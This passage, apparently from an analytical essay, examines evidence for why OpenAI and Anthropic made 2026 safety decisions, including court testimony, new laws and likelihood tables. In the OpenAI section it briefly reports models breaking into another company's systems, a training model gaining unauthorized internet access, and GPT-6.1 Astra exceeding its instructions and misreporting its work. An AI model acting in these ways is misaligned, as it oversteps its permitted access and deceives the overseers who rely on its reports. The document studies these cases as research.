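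Much more evidence about Altman's dismissal came from a lawsuit over a different matter. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. These lawyers had good reason to look for signs of dishonesty. OpenAI's lawyers had the opposite aim, and they questioned how well the directors had checked their evidence. Both sets of questions are useful to a researcher, although neither side was trying to explain the dismissal.

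The testimony made the board's vague statement more specific. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that "smaller interactions" had made her doubt whether she could trust him, according to Courthouse News. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman told different people opposite things. These accounts support distrust as the main explanation and make it less likely that a single alarming discovery triggered the dismissal.

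The new evidence also helps explain the timing. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the remaining board was not obviously friendly with Altman. If so, some directors wanted Altman to go because they distrusted him, but they acted in November 2023 because the board's membership had changed.

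Press accounts of the testimony are not a full substitute for transcripts. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence, while *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he spent months. In the deposition, "at least a year" is how long he had been considering the removal, which doesn't establish how long he spent collecting evidence.

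These witnesses are not all independent. In a 52-page memo for the directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to several of the people it named. The memo and Murati's testimony therefore partly repeat one person's beliefs. Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves, so their evidence adds more, though Toner also said that Sutskever's concerns were a starting point for the decision.

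The role of safety is still unclear. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same episode, but he relied on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had been reviewed. Her account doesn't necessarily contradict the WilmerHale summary, because directors could have objected to a false statement about a safety review without thinking the model was dangerous. Dated messages between Altman and the lawyers would show what each had said.

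Altman disputes the accusations and testified that he was honest and trustworthy. Quartz (2026) reports that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given little justification for it. When Musk's lawyer raised the directors' accusations, Altman mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony. These answers are weak evidence either way, since a well-prepared witness might give them whether or not the accusations were true.

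Sutskever's financial interests make his evidence somewhat more credible. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging the company's chief executive. But he also had a reason to justify a vote he had publicly regretted within days. He may have regretted only what followed the vote, so his regret doesn't show that he had stopped believing the accusations.

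There is less evidence about why Altman came back. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Microsoft had proposed to hire Altman and other staff, and the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Courthouse News reported that jurors also saw texts in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed new board members. A public excerpt from Sutskever's deposition ends just after a lawyer asks why the board reinstated Altman. A researcher would need the directors' messages from that weekend to find out which pressure was decisive.

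In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit concerned OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

### Laws and promises that create records

Researchers can't rely on lawsuits to produce records from every company they want to study, but California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, creates some records without one. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version with a justification. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents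 to the state, but those reports are exempt from public-records requests. Companies may redact what they publish but must keep the full text for five years, which could help a later court or regulator.

Like DuPont's public statements, such a justification doesn't show how anyone reached the decision. Zhu also found no sign that companies had become more open about their changes since the law took effect. The companies' accounts did not identify 60 per cent of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

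The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice must review their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a note on how and why it changed. The AI Office may therefore build a better archive than the public has.

In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described bills under consideration in New York and Illinois that aimed to increase transparency and included annual audits by outsiders. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers can't yet learn much from records made under it.

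A voluntary measure could reveal more about decisions inside a company. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators might see a warning reach managers and hear the discussion that follows. Their value to researchers will depend on whether they can keep their notes and publish without the company's approval.

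### Why compliance scores do not reveal causes

Several studies score AI developers on whether they kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 companies on 30 points drawn from commitments that the companies began signing in July 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies earned a point only if their own public documents showed that they had done what they promised. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights, but some may have protected them well and had good reason not to describe how.

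A high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did. In part of their search, Wang and colleagues looked for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so a practice could earn a point even if it began before the promise. Eight companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no audio or image models.

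The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the scores partly measure which companies found the promises easy to make. To show that a promise had an effect, a researcher would need something like a memo from late 2023 proposing a new security programme and citing the White House commitment as the reason.

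Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, with results from 8 to 34 per cent. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework that came third. The scores measure what companies promise, not whether they keep those promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with strong private practices and a thin framework could score worse than one with weak practices and a detailed framework. Companies can also fall short of their frameworks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing the model), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Independent audits could reveal such gaps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that no standardised external audits exist.

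Even a reliable audit would show only whether a company had kept its promise, not why. The company might have kept it for fear of a fine or because doing so required almost no sacrifice, and these explanations lead to different predictions about what the company will do when the promise becomes hard to keep.

### Studying people who can answer back

Sagan and Vaughan studied past decisions, but AI developers are still making theirs, and their staff can read a study, dispute it and write the next document with it in mind. If researchers announce that they treat a certain phrase in a memo as evidence of commercial pressure, employees may stop using the phrase. The material under study also changes quickly. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

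Some evidence may never become available. Sutskever sent his memo to the directors by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. It reached the court anyway, but lawyers still held a similar memo about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, when Sutskever gave his deposition. Where staff routinely use disappearing messages, the lack of a written warning is weak evidence that nobody gave one.

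Former employees can fill some of these gaps, but many have had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. People who speak despite such pressure may be unusually worried or angry, so their views may not be typical of former employees.

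Living witnesses are still a great advantage, since researchers can ask them about meetings that nobody recorded. The interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) took place in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and partly covered how companies decide which systems to deploy. The participants included seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who had left such companies. The promise of anonymity probably made them franker, but it also means readers can't check whether a scientist was present at a decision or only heard about it. Research scientists may also know more about the warnings than about how the board responded to them.

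Researchers can also record predictions before a company makes a decision. In nine of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, companies weakened more commitments than they strengthened, so a prediction that the next revision will follow this pattern is likely to come true whatever the company's reasons.

It would be better to predict which commitments will change. If competition drives the revisions, we would expect companies to weaken the commitments that would delay a planned release, and managers to mention rivals' products when discussing the changes. If staff have learned that a test is uninformative, we would expect them to propose a replacement, even when no release is at risk. Outsiders could check which commitments changed, and whether a new test had replaced an old one, as soon as the company published the revision, but they might have to wait years for a lawsuit or an investigation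 to reveal the internal discussions.

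## Testing explanations of two AI developers' decisions

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training and releasing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. That summer OpenAI paused some of its training over safety concerns, and in September it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In each case, the company may have followed its own safety rules or findings, given way to pressure from government, customers, investors or the public, or acted because of its position relative to competitors.

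| Explanation | What should appear if it explains Anthropic's change | What should appear if it explains OpenAI's pauses and held-back model |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Before February 2026, staff complain that the pledge harms safety work, and the new policy changes the parts they complained about | A written standard or a test result comes before each pause, and work resumes once staff have fixed the problem |
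| Outside pressure | Before the change, an investor, customer or official asks for a looser policy | Before each pause, an official, customer or investor asks for one, or managers discuss a threatened law |
| Competition | As the pledge comes closer to forcing a pause, managers discuss what rivals would gain, and the new policy makes pausing depend on rivals | Before each pause, managers conclude that they are far enough ahead to wait, or that a flawed release would help a rival |

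Outside pressure is the easiest of these explanations to fit to any decision. Investors might want a company to release models quickly or to avoid scandals, so the explanation could never be wrong if any investor's concern counted as support. The table therefore specifies the direction of the pressure. But anyone who writes such predictions now already knows what both companies did, so a successful prediction is weaker evidence than one registered in January 2026 would have been.

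Because the explanations can be combined, the calculations below start with five possibilities at 20 per cent each: findings alone, pressure alone, competition alone, findings with competition, and findings with pressure. "With" means that neither cause would have been enough by itself. Omitting pressure with competition and all three together makes these five look somewhat more probable than they are. All the likelihood ratios are illustrative judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

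### Anthropic's pledge

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework. In the 2023 version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

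Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, commits the company to a delay in only two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it will hold back until it matches them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, when it issued version 3.4, which still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

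Anthropic and its staff gave several reasons for the change. Version 3.0 attributes it to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says, though, that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the strictest requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone.

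The fullest account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite. He doesn't entirely agree with the official documents. He writes that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that the change was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws. These differences make it less likely that everyone involved was repeating an agreed story, but they all had a reason to defend the decision.

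#### What supports each explanation

Karnofsky's essay contains the best evidence for the findings explanation. He says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, although he does not think staff made unreasonable judgements.

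This admission is fairly credible because it makes Anthropic's risk assessments look less reliable. NASA's engineers had also judged a risk in an organisation where calling it unacceptable would have been very damaging. But the admission is not evidence that findings alone explain the decision. The pledge put pressure on the assessments because a pause would have hurt the company, and would have hurt it much less if its rivals had paused too.

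Unclear tests don't by themselves explain why Anthropic dropped the pause either, though they are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk from its models' biological knowledge was low. It turned on stronger safeguards as a precaution, and found that it could do so at reasonable cost. More than nine months later, despite a large trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It could have gone on treating unclear results as dangerous, but at the higher levels that would have meant stopping while its rivals continued.

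The new policy keeps the safeguards from May 2025 and adds regular risk reports, which fits Karnofsky's claim that the aim was to preserve what had worked. A company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals might have done the same, since those safeguards had not slowed it down much.

The competition explanation fits the text of version 3.0 very well, because both promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* both quoted the remark from the same interview with *Time*, so it counts as one piece of evidence. It adds little to the evidence from the policy itself, because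 a senior executive would be expected to repeat the policy's argument.

The timing is somewhat hard to explain by competition alone. According to Karnofsky, the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The company could therefore have waited until a rival forced the choice. He says it did not wait because the pledge was already distorting its work every day, and because abandoning it at the last possible moment would have encouraged other companies to lower their standards. But a company interested only in competition might also have acted early, to avoid breaking its promise when everyone was watching.

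There is little sign of outside pressure. Attack of the Fanboy, a video-game news site and a weak source on finance, reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of about $380 billion, and that Kaplan denied giving in to market incentives. We would expect him to deny this whether or not it was true. Karnofsky's dates make it unlikely that the funding round inspired the proposal, but investors could still have influenced when the board accepted it. The political climate that Anthropic described is a lack of government action, not a request from an official to loosen the company's policy. The lack of action matters mainly because no law would make competitors stop too.

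Critics of the change mostly argued about whether it was right. Karnofsky describes people who expect AI companies to behave badly when it matters and so want the most rigid promises possible. He accepts that flexible policies leave more room for self-serving reasoning, but argues that a rigid promise can force a company to make choices that harm safety. One reader replied that the weaker commitments were no surprise, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for government regulation.

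Possible self-serving reasoning also affects the test. Karnofsky may sincerely believe that pausing alone would make the world less safe, but that belief was convenient for his employer. DuPont's managers had a similar commercial reason to find their scientists' advice convincing.

#### How far the numbers move

Each ratio in the table below compares the probability of the evidence under the named explanations with its probability under findings alone. Each range runs from the ratio if the evidence is weak to the ratio if it is strong. The last two columns show the results of moving only that ratio to its strong end.

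| Evidence | Who wrote it | Likelihood ratio (author's illustrative judgement) | Competition played a part | Findings played a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the weak end | | | 57% | 66% |
| Version 3.0 makes delay depend on rivals | Anthropic | 2 to 10 for competition, alone or with findings | 87% | 61% |
| Karnofsky describes a year of problems with the pledge | An Anthropic employee | 0.7 to 0.3 for competition alone and for pressure alone | 55% | 82% |
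| No outsider is publicly known to have asked for the change | Nobody (a gap in press reports and company documents) | 0.9 to 0.7 for pressure, alone or with findings | 61% | 66% |
| Everything at the strong end | | | 87% | 78% |

The probability that competition played a part started at 40 per cent, because two of the five possibilities included it, and rises to between 57 and 87 per cent. Nearly all the movement comes from the first ratio. Someone who thinks that a company acting only on its findings would still have tied its promises to rivals will end near the lower figure. The probability that findings played a part started at 60 per cent and rises to between 66 and 78 per cent, which is not a large increase.

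Findings combined with competition are the most probable single explanation, at 34 to 67 per cent. Without Karnofsky's account, this explanation and competition alone would be equally likely. The probability of outside pressure is 6 to 26 per cent, but the higher figure is probably more realistic because investors rarely publish what they ask for.

Several private documents could settle most of this. Karnofsky's first proposal from February 2025 would show whether he was already arguing about rivals or only about distorted risk assessments. Under version 3.0, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the board's papers may contain an estimate of what the company would lose by pausing. A forecast of lost customers would support the explanation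 based on competition. Dated records of the questions investors asked before the funding round would be the best test of outside pressure.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026, which the table lists in order. The same explanation may not fit them all. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Astra is OpenAI's name for its most advanced line of models.

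| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped some uses of its leading models in its research systems | The Hugging Face breach, in which its models broke into another company's systems |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | The breach and the results for Astra |
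| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Began to release GPT-6 Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was not good enough at staying within its instructions and reporting its work |
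| 1 October | Resumed training, later announcing that it would block internet access | It had repaired the weaknesses that testing revealed |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | It offered better professional work at lower cost |

The date of 20 September is calculated from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a typo that dropped a digit. Both reports rely on the same OpenAI statement, so their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation.

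#### Rules and test results

The August decisions fit the findings explanation well, because OpenAI set its safety standard before it had the evaluation result and paused work shortly after the result. It first published the standard, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under this framework, a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded "last night", from evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out this level. OpenAI then paused the work that did not meet its new security rules.

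The two-week pause went further than this rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company needed an approach that extended "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. So the pause is better evidence that the company responded to what it had learned than that it obeyed an existing rule. Work restarted in stages, beginning with smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run resumed only after the company had introduced new requirements.

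All these documents come from OpenAI itself. It said the changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, a claim that also makes the company look conscientious. It also estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. This estimate is more useful because an outside evaluator with access could check it.

The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that in tests the model could act beyond its instructions and give inaccurate accounts of its work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI had used this standard before the cancellation. On 1 September it praised the original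 Astra for the same quality and called it "our most aligned model to date".

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that could block a model from internal use, not a rule about public release. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a poor product, so OpenAI could have held it back to avoid annoying customers, and its public statement would have been much the same.

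#### Pressure and competition

Outside pressure existed. The Hugging Face breach was public before the August pauses, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act and calls from American lawmakers for action on the risks. The pressure explanation therefore passes a hoop test. But a serious breach would have alarmed both the company's engineers and the lawmakers, so this evidence does little to show whether the engineers' concern or the lawmakers' pressure mattered.

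A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If so, the government did not formally order the delay, but the company may still have hoped that acting early would make a law less likely.

The dates of the announcements are some evidence against the explanation that OpenAI paused mainly for publicity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI "is pausing" some work, but OpenAI's own post from the day before described the two-week pause in the past tense. In September, OpenAI also stopped training several days before the public heard about it. A company that paused mainly to reassure people would probably have told them sooner.

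OpenAI also waited until 23 October to announce that it had resumed training on 1 October. It may have wanted to keep getting credit for the pause, or it may have been waiting for METR and Redwood Research, outside evaluators that reported on its internal systems on 22 October. They had found several new vulnerabilities. If these existed on 1 October, OpenAI resumed training with weaknesses it did not know about. That would weaken the claim that the problem had been solved, but it would not make OpenAI's stated reason for pausing false.

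Investors could have pushed the companies either to release models or to hold them back. In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios pointed out that the pauses might put their models on different release schedules. OpenAI later postponed its listing until 2027. If it postponed before deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra, it had less need to impress investors with a new model that autumn. If it postponed afterwards, the held-back release may have been one of the reasons.

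Competition explains OpenAI's decision less well than Anthropic's. OpenAI slowed down days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. A company thinking only about its rival would usually have kept going. OpenAI might have felt able to wait if it believed it was ahead. On 3 September, it claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), but this was after the August pauses, and there is no public evidence that managers relied on such a lead when they decided to pause.

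A lead could more easily explain the later decision about GPT-6.1. By late September OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, so skipping an update would have hurt it less than delaying the original Astra. In November it released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing looks competitive, but OpenAI also had good reason to release a replacement as soon as one was ready.

#### How the evidence adds up

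The next table covers the whole series of decisions from August to October, using the same five starting possibilities and method as for Anthropic.

| Evidence | Who wrote it | Likelihood ratio (author's illustrative judgement) | Findings played a part | Pressure played a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the weak end | | | 69% | 46% |
| Standards came before the results | OpenAI | 0.8 to 0.4 for pressure alone and for competition alone | 81% | 43% |
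| OpenAI slowed while Anthropic said it need not | Journalists, reporting both companies' statements | 0.7 to 0.2 for competition alone, and 0.9 to 0.5 for findings with competition | 73% | 55% |
| A public breach and lawmakers' calls for action | Journalists and a member of Congress | 1.2 to 2 for pressure, alone or with findings | 66% | 58% |
| Pauses began before OpenAI announced them | OpenAI, compared with press reports | 0.9 to 0.5 for pressure alone | 75% | 41% |
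| Everything at the strong end | | | 88% | 60% |

The explanation based on findings started with a probability of 60 per cent and ended between 69 and 88 per cent. The conclusion that findings played some part is reasonably secure for the August pauses, which most of the evidence concerns. It is less secure for GPT-6.1 Astra, which might deserve its own calculation if more evidence appeared.

The pressure explanation started at a probability of 40 per cent, and its final probability depends on which values a reader picks from the ranges for each piece of evidence. It could stay at 40 per cent if the reader treats the lawmakers' calls as weak evidence and the late announcements as strong, or rise to 67 per cent if the reader does the opposite. The public evidence therefore isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI would have paused if the Hugging Face breach had remained secret.

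Private messages from three moments would help most. Those from 6 and 7 August could show whether managers discussed officials or lawmakers before they approved the pause on Astra work. The order that began the two-week pause would establish its exact date. For the September decision, a researcher would want the results of the same tests on GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. If GPT-6.1 did clearly worse than the other two, the safety explanation would gain strong support. If all three did about equally well, something else probably stopped the release, and the researcher could next check messages between the sales and safety teams. People who attended the meeting could also say whether anyone argued for releasing the model and, if so, why they lost.

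### A prediction about pausing alone

In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading AI company pause or slow its work alone "by a significant amount". Six months later OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival said it saw no need to. If OpenAI really did stop what it said it had stopped, this refutes the stronger claim that competition never lets a company stop by itself.

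The OpenAI case doesn't refute Karnofsky's own prediction. OpenAI's two best-documented pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, while he was worried about a pause that might last for years. By November OpenAI was claiming that GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is only the company's claim about one test, but it suggests that short pauses had not left it far behind. A long pause could turn out very differently. "A significant amount" would also need a definition before the prediction is tested on another case. For example, the prediction could count as wrong if a company stopped training its best models for three months while a competitor released a better one.

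Anthropic changed a promise about the future, while OpenAI changed what it was doing at the time, so the two decisions are not exact opposites. A company can still pause without having pledged to, as version 3.0 allows Anthropic to do. Keeping a safety framework also does not guarantee that a company will pause next time.

The sources on the two companies also differ. Much of what we know about Anthropic's reasons comes from a long essay by Karnofsky, an employee who was willing to describe internal pressure. OpenAI explained itself mainly through unsigned company posts, which are less likely to mention rivals or money. An equally frank account from someone at OpenAI might make competition look more important there too. Anthropic may have to publish more evidence. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, version 3.0 requires it to publish how comparisons with competitors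 affected its judgement. A researcher could compare any such report with Karnofsky's essay to see whether the company still gives the same reasons when a real release depends on them.
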